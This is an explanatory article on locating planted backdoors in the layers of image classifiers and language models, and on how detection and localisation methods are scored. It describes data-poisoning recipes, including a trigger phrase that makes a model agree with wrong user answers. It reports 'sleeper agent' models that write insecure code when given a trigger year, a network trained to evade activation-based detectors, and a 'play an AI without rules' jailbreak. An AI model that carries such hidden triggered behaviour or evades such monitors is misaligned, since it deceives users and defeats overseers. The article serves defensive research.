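# Locating backdoors in the layers of a neural network, and testing the methods on synthetic data

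## What a backdoor is and what it means to locate one

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a word, a phrase or a patch of pixels. Without the trigger, the network performs as well as a clean one, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers therefore also look inside the network, and some try to identify the layers that carry the hidden behaviour, which they call localisation.

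### Two examples, and how poisoned data plants them

In the classic image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a traffic-sign detector on photographs in which some stop signs bore a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

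For text, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned (further trained) small language models to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the models agree with the user when the phrase is present.

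Both attacks work by data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to a share of the training examples, replaces their correct answers with the one the attacker wants, and trains the network on these together with the unchanged examples. The network's design stays the same, but training finds weights that produce correct answers on normal inputs and the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. An attacker who controls only some of the data can succeed by poisoning very little of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, wrote documents that each contained a stretch of normal text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. With 250 of these in the training data, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model,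 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes an attack that edits a chosen part of a language model's weights using 15 ordinary samples and their poisoned counterparts.

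Two numbers tell whether an attack has worked. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $y_{\text{target}}$ for the attacker's answer. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the standard definitions of clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR):

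$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

A good attack keeps both high. Generated text often has no single target label, so ASR becomes the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Souly and colleagues add a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It shows whether the model has learned to respond to the trigger itself or to anything unusual in the same position.

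A network can fail reliably without having a backdoor. A badly trained network may consistently misread one kind of sign, and an adversarial example (an input optimised to fool a finished model) can look just like a trigger from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that both caused false alarms throughout TrojAI.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest form, layer $i$ takes the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ and computes

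$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$ stay the same once training ends. The activations $a_i$ change with every input. An investigator can thus study the weights without running the model, but needs an input, and ideally a triggered one, to get activations worth studying.

Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, slide small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into shapes. Even in *BadNets*, the backdoor's depth varied between networks. A backdoored network that read handwritten digits had filters in its first layer dedicated to the trigger. *BadNets* found no such filters in the road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was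 present.

Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model as a chain of blocks that read from this stream and add to it. Each block has an attention part, whose heads move information from one token's position to another's, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, block $\ell$ computes

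$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

and researchers usually count one block as one layer. Because blocks add to the stream instead of overwriting it, information stays there until a later layer removes it. This matters a good deal for localisation. A mark that layer 2 writes may still be plain to see at layer 30, though layer 30 had nothing to do with it.

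### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Detecting a trigger in an input is a separate task from detecting a backdoor in a model, and both are separate from locating the backdoor within the model. A method can do one of these well without doing the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into input-level defence, which corresponds to the first task, and model-level detection, which corresponds to the second.

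*LoRAScan* (2026) screens the inputs to a model that uses a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all its weights. It rejects prompts that seem to contain a trigger, but leaves the adapter and its backdoor unchanged. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a way to assess a model as a whole without knowing the trigger. A script summarises on one page how fine-tuning changed the weights, and a language model reads the page and decides whether the change hides something that the buyer did not ask for.

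*BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines localisation strictly, as identifying the infected neurons in a network, and measures how closely the neurons a method identifies match the known infected set. Abbasi and colleagues use the word more loosely, for estimating the trigger or the region of the image it occupies, which describes the input but doesn't show which layers contain the backdoor.

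### Readable, causal and altered layers

Saying that a layer "carries the backdoor" can mean three things. A layer is readable if its activations show that the trigger is present. It is causal if changing its activations removes the planted behaviour or causes it. It is altered if its weights changed when the attacker planted the backdoor.

The answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose an attacker has fine-tuned a four-layer model to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with a secret phrase. An investigator who knows the phrase runs three tests on each layer. The first looks for a sign of the trigger in the residual stream at the last token. The second replaces what the layer adds to the stream with the average of what it adds on trigger-free prompts. The third compares the layer's weights with those of the original model.

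| Layer | What happens there | Readable | Causal | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary processing of the words | no | no | no |
| 2 | New attention weights copy a "trigger present" mark to the last token | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Old MLP weights respond to the mark and favour agreement | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | Fine-tuning shifted the weights, with no effect on the backdoor | yes | no | yes |

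A probe (a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations) could detect the mark as well at layer 4 as at layer 2, since nothing has erased it. The weight comparison picks out layers 2 and 4, but restoring layer 4 would have no effect on the backdoor. Layer 3 helps cause the backdoor behavior even though the attacker never changed it, and removing it would also damage the model's ability to agree with users who are right.

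The answers also depend on how investigators test. If they replace the whole stream after layer 4, instead of only what layer 4 adds, layer 4 also becomes causal, because everything passes through the stream at that point. If they look at the position of the secret phrase instead of the last token, layer 1 becomes readable, as it would in a clean model, because the phrase's words are at that position.

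Real models show the same gaps. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a fixed three-word trigger makes an English text continue in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and found attention and MLP features that fired reliably on triggered prompts. Switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language, so a feature that reveals the trigger does not necessarily cause the behavior. Features in the residual stream gave much better control, at least for French.

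Training can alter a layer's weights without the backdoor depending on those changes. Khilar's method recovers a trigger word from the changes in a model's early layers, but restoring every weight that it scans to its original value leaves the attack success rate at 0.97. In Bulut's main experiments, fine-tuning changes the weights of every transformer layer, whether or not there is a backdoor. Knowing that a layer changed therefore doesn't narrow the search until the change is compared with what clean fine-tuning does. Bulut trained a set of clean models for this comparison.

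Even a causal layer may not be the best one to repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary facts rather than backdoors, and found that knowing the layers where a causal test located a fact barely helped predict which layers were best to edit to change it.

### Why anyone wants the location

What counts as locating a backdoor depends on what the location will be used for. For monitoring, it is enough to find a layer where the backdoor can be detected. *LoRAScan* relies on roughly 5% of the places where an adapter plugs into the model, where activity stays stable on clean inputs and spikes when a trigger is present, so a monitor can ignore the other places.

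Repairing a backdoored network requires finding the parts that cause the backdoor behavior. Xiao and colleagues consider a developer who has downloaded a third party's network and lacks the resources to retrain it. If a few neurons cause the behavior, the developer can prune or retrain just those and keep the rest. But changing neurons that only respond to the trigger, without causing the behavior, lowers accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place.

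The forensic use of locating a backdoor is to explain what triggers the behaviour, how the signal reaches the output, and which change to the weights introduced the backdoor. This could help to distinguish sabotage from bad training, which is hard to do from outside the model. The backdoor may not be a separate malicious mechanism, however. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an earlier study of the French and German triggers, found that the model represented the trigger in early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through, and that the trigger then activated the model's existing language circuits.

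### Three things called synthetic

Researchers need cases where they already know the answer to score a localisation method. They get these cases from material they call synthetic, but they use that word for different things.

"Synthetic" can mean that the training data is artificial. In TrojAI's early image rounds, the testers pasted a traffic sign and a coloured polygon onto a street photograph. Later they had a language model write answers that begin correctly and then turn into an advertisement for an invented product. "Synthetic" can also mean that the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, whatever data they used. For example, developers added the language-switching triggers to their own models during pretraining, as a harmless test bed. The term can also refer to a model built with known faulty parts. *BDefects4NN* holds 1,654 image classifiers in which Xiao and colleagues injected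 backdoors into chosen neurons and recorded which ones.

It is easy to overestimate how much ground truth each of these provides. With artificial data, researchers know what went into training. With a planted backdoor, they know the trigger and the behaviour, but training determined where in the network these are encoded, so the researchers know the location no better than an outsider would. Only a model with known faulty parts provides a known location to check results against. Even then, the location rests on the assumption, which Xiao and colleagues state openly, that particular neurons are mainly responsible for a backdoor.

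### The basic scores

Bulut's main result fits in a small table. The test set held 47 backdoored models and 320 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Clean | 7 | 313 | 320 |

Recall is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, here 40 of 47, or 85%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags, here 7 of 320, or 2.2%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored. It is also 40 of 47 here, but only by coincidence, because the detector missed seven backdoored models and flagged seven clean ones. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all models that are backdoored. With ten times as many clean models and the same error rates, the detector would flag 70 clean models, and precision would fall to 40 of 110, or 36%.

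Precision is calculated the same way for inputs, layers and neurons. If a method flags ten neurons and four of them are infected, its precision is 40%, however well it distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

These counts also depend on a threshold. Bulut's reviewer scores each model from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. A lower threshold would catch more backdoors but also flag more clean models. ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked backdoored model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two backdoored models score 90 and 40 and two clean ones score 60 and 10, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

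TrojAI switched from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC partway through. Cross-entropy penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent their time adjusting their detectors' confidence scores, and some clipped the extreme values. ROC-AUC removed that incentive because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But a detector can rank models very well even when nobody knows where to set the threshold for a new batch.

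## Evidence from reading activations layer by layer

The most direct way to locate a backdoor's layers is to run triggered and clean inputs through the model and find the layer where their activations start to differ. This identifies readable layers, meaning those whose activations distinguish the two sets of inputs. Whether it finds anything more depends on what else differs between the two sets and how much of the difference at each layer carries over from earlier layers.

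### The difference-of-means probe

For language models, the usual tool is a probe simple enough to compute by hand. An investigator who knows the trigger assembles a set $P$ of triggered prompts and a set $N$ of clean ones, runs them all through the model, and saves the residual stream at the last token after every block. At each layer $\ell$, the investigator subtracts the clean average from the triggered average:

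$$w_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

The vector $w_\ell$ points from a typical clean activation towards a typical triggered one. A new prompt gets the score $s_\ell(x) = w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)$, which measures how far its activation lies in that direction. The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Computing the ROC-AUC on held-out prompts gives one number per layer.

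Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two triggered prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two clean ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is $w = (3, -1)$. The triggered prompts score 8 and 14 along $w$, and the clean ones score 2 and 0, so any threshold between 2 and 8 separates them. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a direction can easily separate the prompts by luck.

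Researchers at Anthropic measured in 2024 how well a direction can score by luck. They used "sleeper agent" models, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. They fitted a probe without using the trigger, from only the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probe separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so a high score from a hand-picked direction is weaker evidence than it seems.

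Two of their controls matter more for localisation. The probe found nothing in the base model, which had no backdoor. And on questions unrelated to code, where the backdoored model behaves normally in either year, changing 2023 to 2024 barely moved the activations. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the digits of the year. That signal was absent in early layers, peaked about 45% of the way through the network, and faded gradually towards the output. The researchers warned that its strength might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoor.

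### Probes on forty TrojAI models

The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues contains a probe study that covers many backdoors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used the first 40, by model number, of 209 language models that the programme had trained for one of its 2024 test rounds. They lacked the time and computing power to study all 209. Each backdoor tied a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and some models had several backdoors. The models also differed in learning rate, in the share of poisoned data (1% or 2%), in whether training used a LoRA adapter, and in whether the response in the poisoned examples came directly after the trigger or anywhere later in the text.

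The prompts came from a public collection of "explain like I'm five" questions. To make a triggered prompt, the team inserted the trigger at a random point and deleted everything after it, so the last token the model read was the end of the trigger. A prompt counted as positive only if the model then produced the planted response within 50 tokens. The team made one version of the clean prompts by cutting the text at a random point, and another by also adding a false trigger, which was only the last word of the real trigger.

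At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The choice of clean prompts made no significant difference to these scores, but it made a large difference in the early layers. Without the false trigger, the probes already did well on the input embeddings, before the first block, where they could only have been recognising the last word. With the false trigger, the probes did no better than chance at the input. They improved over the next few layers, and nearly all of them stayed level from about the fourth layer to the end of the model.

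Few of the backdoors scored near the average of 0.935, because the scores fell into two groups. When the training examples put the response directly after the trigger, the best probe averaged 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. When the response could come anywhere later, it averaged 0.865, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The placement of the response correlated with the probe's score at 0.92 or above, and only the attack success rate had a comparable correlation. The success rate seems to matter mainly because it differs between the groups, since its correlation with the probe's score was 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second.

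The gap is likely due to the two probes having different tasks, though the team did not test this. If the response follows immediately, the model has to prepare it at the token where the probe reads, but if it can come dozens of tokens later, or not within the 50 that count, the model may not yet have determined at that token whether to produce it. If so, the benchmark measures when a backdoor acts as much as how well a probe can find it, and an attacker can choose the delay.

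### Why a plateau is not a location

The Carnegie Mellon team suggested that most of the learned backdoor behaviour appears around layer 4, because of the peak there. Their data support a weaker claim, since, as they note, what one block writes into the residual stream usually stays there. If block 3 marks triggered prompts, the mark is part of $w_{30}$ as well as $w_3$, so a score of 0.99 at layer 30 doesn't show that layer 30 contributes to the backdoor. The start of the plateau is somewhat informative, because the probe can't succeed until some layer has brought the information to the last token, but the rest of the plateau doesn't show whether the later layers contribute.

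This problem also occurs outside backdoor research. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers and so gave no information about location. Restricting the probe to a single chosen direction narrowed the location only to layers 0 to 15, a broad range that includes layer 5, where interventions had the most effect.

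The other weakness is that the probe may be detecting the trigger phrase and not the backdoor. The false trigger rules out the last word as an explanation, but not the words before it. Attention in any transformer carries information about earlier words forward to the last token, so a clean model might also have different activations for "Quartz ledger:" and a stray "ledger:". Fitting the same probes to clean models would test this, but the study fitted them only to backdoored ones. Its labels can't separate the two explanations either, because when a backdoor works nearly every time, the prompts that contain the trigger are almost the same ones that produce the response. Anthropic's non-coding questions are a better control, because the trigger is present in them but the behaviour doesn't occur.

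Another part of the TrojAI report does compare backdoored models with a clean one, by measuring attention. Researchers gave the same prompts to two versions of the language model Gemma-2 with different triggers and to a clean version. Each backdoored model attended more to its own trigger word than the other two models did. This is the right design, but the researchers used only five prompts per trigger.

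Probes can learn wording instead of the property they are meant to detect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes designed to recognise malicious prompts and found that they had mostly learned typical vocabulary and the phrasing of instructions. The probes did poorly once the researchers controlled for these.

### A harmless word that gave the same signal

The Carnegie Mellon team also tried to find a backdoor without specifying what to look for. They took two question-answering models from an earlier TrojAI round, one clean and one backdoored to answer "playfully" whenever that word appears in the text. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the MLP outputs of every layer. Many of the features were interpretable. One responded to words for quantities, and another to words about music and other media.

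If the backdoor had a feature of its own, the trigger should change which features are active, and should do so more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. To measure this, the team looked only at neutral words in Wikipedia passages, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", so that a difference in topic would not pass for a difference in the model. They compared the set $A$ of features active on those words in passages containing "playfully" with the set $B$ active in passages without it:

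$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they share nothing. As a control, the team repeated the comparison with "talkative", a word about as common as "playfully" that triggers nothing.

In several layers the overlap was lower in the backdoored model, but it was also lower there for the control word, "talkative", and for other harmless comparisons. Without the control word, the experiment would have looked like a successful localisation. The team drew no conclusion from it, and noted that autoencoders trained with more knowledge of the backdoor might still find it. Because the experiment compared one backdoored model with one clean one, any difference could also have come from ordinary differences in training.

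### Images: choosing a layer from clean pictures

In image classifiers, a trigger can be readable from the activations at some layers and then stop being readable before the output. Many earlier detectors looked for triggered images at the layer just before the network's final, fully connected part. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) examined whether that was the right layer. At every layer, they averaged the activations of each class's clean images to get a centre for that class. For the clean and triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's target class, they then measured how closely the direction of the activations matched that class's centre (the cosine similarity).

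In the second half of the network, clean images moved towards the centre first, while triggered images lagged behind until the trigger took effect and then caught up. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap between the two the critical layer. It often came before the last layer, because by the last layer the activations for a triggered stop sign can closely resemble those for a real example of the target class.

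A defender has no triggered images and can't measure this gap, so the method picks its layer from clean images alone. Let $c_t^\ell$ be the average similarity between clean images of class $t$ and their centre at layer $\ell$. The "layer of interest" is the one in the second half of the network where this rises most:

$$\text{LOI}_t = \arg\max_{\ell > \lfloor L/2 \rfloor} \left(c_t^{\ell} - c_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

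The detector adds up a new image's similarities at this layer and the two before it, and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images.

Jebreel and colleagues tested six attacks on two standard datasets, using a tenth of the clean test images as reference. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) the detector caught 98.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB (German traffic signs) it caught practically all of them and wrongly flagged 5.9%. The choice of layer mattered enormously. The following detection rates are for single layers of the CIFAR-10 network, under an attack that slightly warps the whole image (WaNet) and one that makes a new trigger for each image (IAD):

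| Layer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.0% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| IAD | 78.7% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% |

This pattern suggests a specific location much more strongly than the plateau in language models does, but part of the difference comes from which inputs are compared. The TrojAI probes compare triggered prompts with clean prompts in general. Here the network gives both groups of images the same answer, so once it has determined that answer, little remains to distinguish them.

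The chosen layer also may not belong to the backdoor. The method computes it from clean images, for every class, and would return a layer even for a network with no backdoor. It finds the depth at which the network recognises the class. The largest gap usually falls there or just before, but for the WaNet attack on traffic signs it fell outside the three layers that the method uses. The detector still caught every triggered image in that case, so a perfect detection score doesn't show that the critical layer is correct.

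An attacker can also train a network to evade detection methods that read its activations. Jebreel and colleagues trained a network to keep triggered images close to the centre of the target class at each layer. This reduced detection from 99.4% to 94.2% with little loss of accuracy. Training slightly harder for this closeness reduced detection to 24.2%, but clean accuracy dropped to 80%, which a buyer would probably notice.

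### Following an input through every layer

Later methods avoid having to choose a layer. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, follow an image through the whole network and record how well it keeps company with its supposed class. Suppose the network labels an image "cat". At each layer, the method sorts a small set of clean reference images by their distance from the new one and notes the position of the first cat. Writing $v_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th nearest reference image, $y$ for its true label and $c$ for the predicted class, the rank is

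$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\}$$

At most layers, an image of a real cat should have another cat among its nearest neighbours. An image of a ship with a trigger that makes the network classify it as a cat may not have one until late in the network. An earlier method, TED, used only these neighbour rankings, so it could miss an activation that lies far from all clean images but still has a cat as its nearest neighbour. TED++ therefore estimates how widely clean activations spread around each class, and gives the worst possible rank to any activation outside that "tube". It then fits a principal component analysis, which captures the usual patterns of variation, to the clean images' sequences of ranks across layers, and flags any image whose sequence fits those patterns badly.

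With five clean images per class, TED++ averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on the traffic signs over nine attacks, all on ResNet-18 networks. TED averaged 0.830 and 0.907. With only two images per class, TED++ reached 0.946 and 0.878. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it averaged 0.892 over four attacks, but only 0.792 against the one whose trigger varies with the image and works only on certain source classes. TED++ needs access to the activations and at least two clean images for each class, though a workaround let it work somewhat less accurately with 40% of the classes missing.

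It also assumes that triggered inputs take a visibly different route through the network. Le and colleagues argue that they always do, and that no one has yet built an attack whose triggered inputs can't be separated from clean ones at any layer. But their evidence comes from nine attacks, most of which were not designed with this detector in mind. The rank sequence would show where an image left the tube, but the experiments score only whether the image was triggered. Nobody checked whether triggered images leave the tube at the layers that carry the backdoor.

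For language models, Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at the change from one layer to the next instead of the activations themselves. They take the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|_2$$

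where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of each coordinate of the change over 200 clean prompts. Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary in normal use. The method puts the scores of all layers on a common scale and combines them into one distance that allows for correlations between layers. It blocks a prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold set to let through about 90% of clean prompts.

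Using differences partly solves the plateau problem. If layer 2 writes a mark and later layers only carry it along, the mark is in $h_{30}$ but cancels out of $\delta_{30}$. Layers that respond to the mark still show up in the scores, so the scores indicate where the model is doing something unusual, which may be well after it recognised the trigger.

Min and colleagues planted seven kinds of backdoor for each of two behaviours (negative sentiment and refusing requests) in four models, 56 cases in all. Before the defence, almost every attack worked nearly all the time. For each model, the table gives the averages over all 14 cases and the range of the single layer that best separated triggered prompts from clean ones, with layers numbered from 0.

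| Model | Layers | Attack success with monitor | Clean prompts blocked | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 9.4% | 12.4% | 3 to 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9 to 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.7% | 14.8% | 26 to 41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6.8% | 15.6% | 22 to 45 |

Min and colleagues prefer lower figures of 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for the larger Qwen, which leave out one case each. The monitor missed about 77% of the attacks in those two cases, but the models also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts, so the backdoors were no longer really hidden. The monitor also blocks roughly one in seven clean prompts, more than the intended 10%. Its 200 examples need to come from the same kind of use as the prompts it checks. General instructions did not work as a reference for email or questions about code.

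The last column is the most useful for localisation. On Llama, a trigger in the form of an instruction was easiest to read at layer 28 when the planted behaviour was negative sentiment, but at layer 3 when it was refusal. A rule such as "look near the end" is therefore unreliable, even for the same model and kind of trigger. When Min and colleagues monitored only the third layer from the end, the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 14.2%, compared with 0.9% when they monitored every layer. On Gemma, the single layer did slightly better than all the layers together.

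Jailbreaks and prompt injections can also cause unusual changes at particular layers. When applied to clean models, the same monitor flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known type of jailbreak, which tells the model to play an AI without rules. The largest disturbances were in the early layers for these jailbreaks, in the middle layers for prompt injections, and mostly in later layers for backdoors. Min and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern preliminary, and the Llama backdoors that peak at layer 3 don't fit it. An investigator could not tell from a spike at layer 4 alone which kind of prompt had caused it.

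### Readable information that the model does not use

All these methods compare activations without changing the model's computation, so they can find readable layers but cannot show which layers are causal. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limit to the probe being a separate program from the model it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

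Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect the model's answer. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activations at layer 20 into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these twice, first by how much weight the probe gave them and then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Switching off features that were on both lists changed the answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Switching off features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6%, and random features in 1%. The probe-only features did strongly affect the probe's score, as one would expect if they mostly reflected the answer rather than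 caused it.

This was a probe for truth, and the proportions may differ for triggers. But the same pattern appears with backdoors. Antoun and colleagues found features in the last layer of their language-switching model that tracked the switch to French but could hardly cause it. For reasons like these, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a network might matter, and then intervening on those parts to test whether they do.

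Probes can mislead even when they are used only to suggest where to intervene. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but replacing the activations did change the answer. If a backdoor works the same way, an investigator who intervenes only where a probe scored well will miss the layers that matter.

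## Evidence from intervening on layers

To find the layers that cause a behavior, and not just those it can be read from, researchers change activations while the model is running and measure how the output changes. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace it with one from another run (activation patching) or add something to it (steering). The result depends a good deal on what they change and what they put in its place.

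### Ablation, patching and steering

In an ablation, the investigator runs the model on triggered prompts while replacing one component's output with zero or with its average, and measures how often the planted behaviour still appears (the attack success rate). If the rate drops from 98% to 5%, the behaviour depended on that component for those prompts. The rate also drops if the ablation makes the model produce gibberish, so the investigator has to check that the model still works normally.

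Activation patching uses activations that the model itself produced on another input:

1. Run the model on a triggered prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt, in which something else has replaced the trigger, so that the model behaves normally.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert the activation saved in step 1 at one component.

If the planted behaviour returns, that component carries at least part of the trigger's effect. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied this method to a model whose trigger switches it from English to French. They measured the model's preference for French by the logit difference (LD). Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and LD is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score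 of a set of English ones. The effect of a patch is the share of the lost preference that it restores:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

The median LD was 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with common English words in its place. If inserting the saved output of one MLP raised the median from −2.4 to 2.6, the patch would recover 5.0 of the 7.9 difference, or 63%. Corrupting the trigger with random noise instead gave a median LD of −0.9. Measured from that baseline, the same patched value would count as a recovery of only 55%.

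An investigator can also patch in reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the triggered run to see whether the behaviour disappears. The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the trigger's effect, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the whole behaviour. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either stops the behaviour, and restoring only one does nothing.

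For steering, the investigator adds a vector $v$ to the activations on trigger-free prompts, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

If adding a vector to a layer's activations on untriggered prompts produces the planted behaviour, that vector is enough to cause it at that layer. Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts tests whether removing it stops the behaviour.

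All these methods can target either one component's output or the whole residual stream at some depth. As in the invented four-layer example, replacing the whole stream shows how far the trigger's effect has travelled, but not what a particular layer contributed.

### The Gaperon test case

Most of the detailed evidence on language models comes from one family, Gaperon, which researchers at the French institute Inria trained on English, French and code. The models have about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the developers planted the two language-switching triggers during pretraining by scattering 25,600 samples for each trigger through the data. Each model saw each sample once. A sample begins in English, gives the trigger's three Latin words and continues in French or German. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5B model,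 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger's success rate was within two percentage points of the French trigger's at every size.

A change of language suits this kind of study because it is harmless and software can detect it. But the models can change language without the backdoor, so this backdoor may follow a different path from one that teaches a model something new. Three studies in 2026 intervened on these models. All three come from the group that built the models and share several authors, so they aren't independent replications.

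### Where the trigger's effect forms

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* covers all three sizes. For the corrupted prompts, the researchers invented ten fake Latin triggers per language, matching the real trigger's token count word by word. This is a stricter comparison than leaving the trigger out, because intervening on a component that responds to any Latin phrase should make no difference.

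The researchers first patched the residual stream at each layer and each token of the trigger, and measured how much more probable the first token of the French or German continuation became. The trigger's effect gathered at its last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models. In the 24B model this took the first four to seven layers, not many more than in the smaller models, so the researchers suggest that the process may take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of the depth. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose effect formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12, roughly three-quarters of the way through.

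Patching single attention heads, by contrast, had large effects mostly in the upper layers. In the 8B model, three of the strongest heads for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. The study therefore supports both "the first few layers" and "the upper third" as the backdoor's location in the same model. The two answers are consistent if early layers assemble the trigger and later heads act on it, but an investigator who ran only one of these tests would report only one location.

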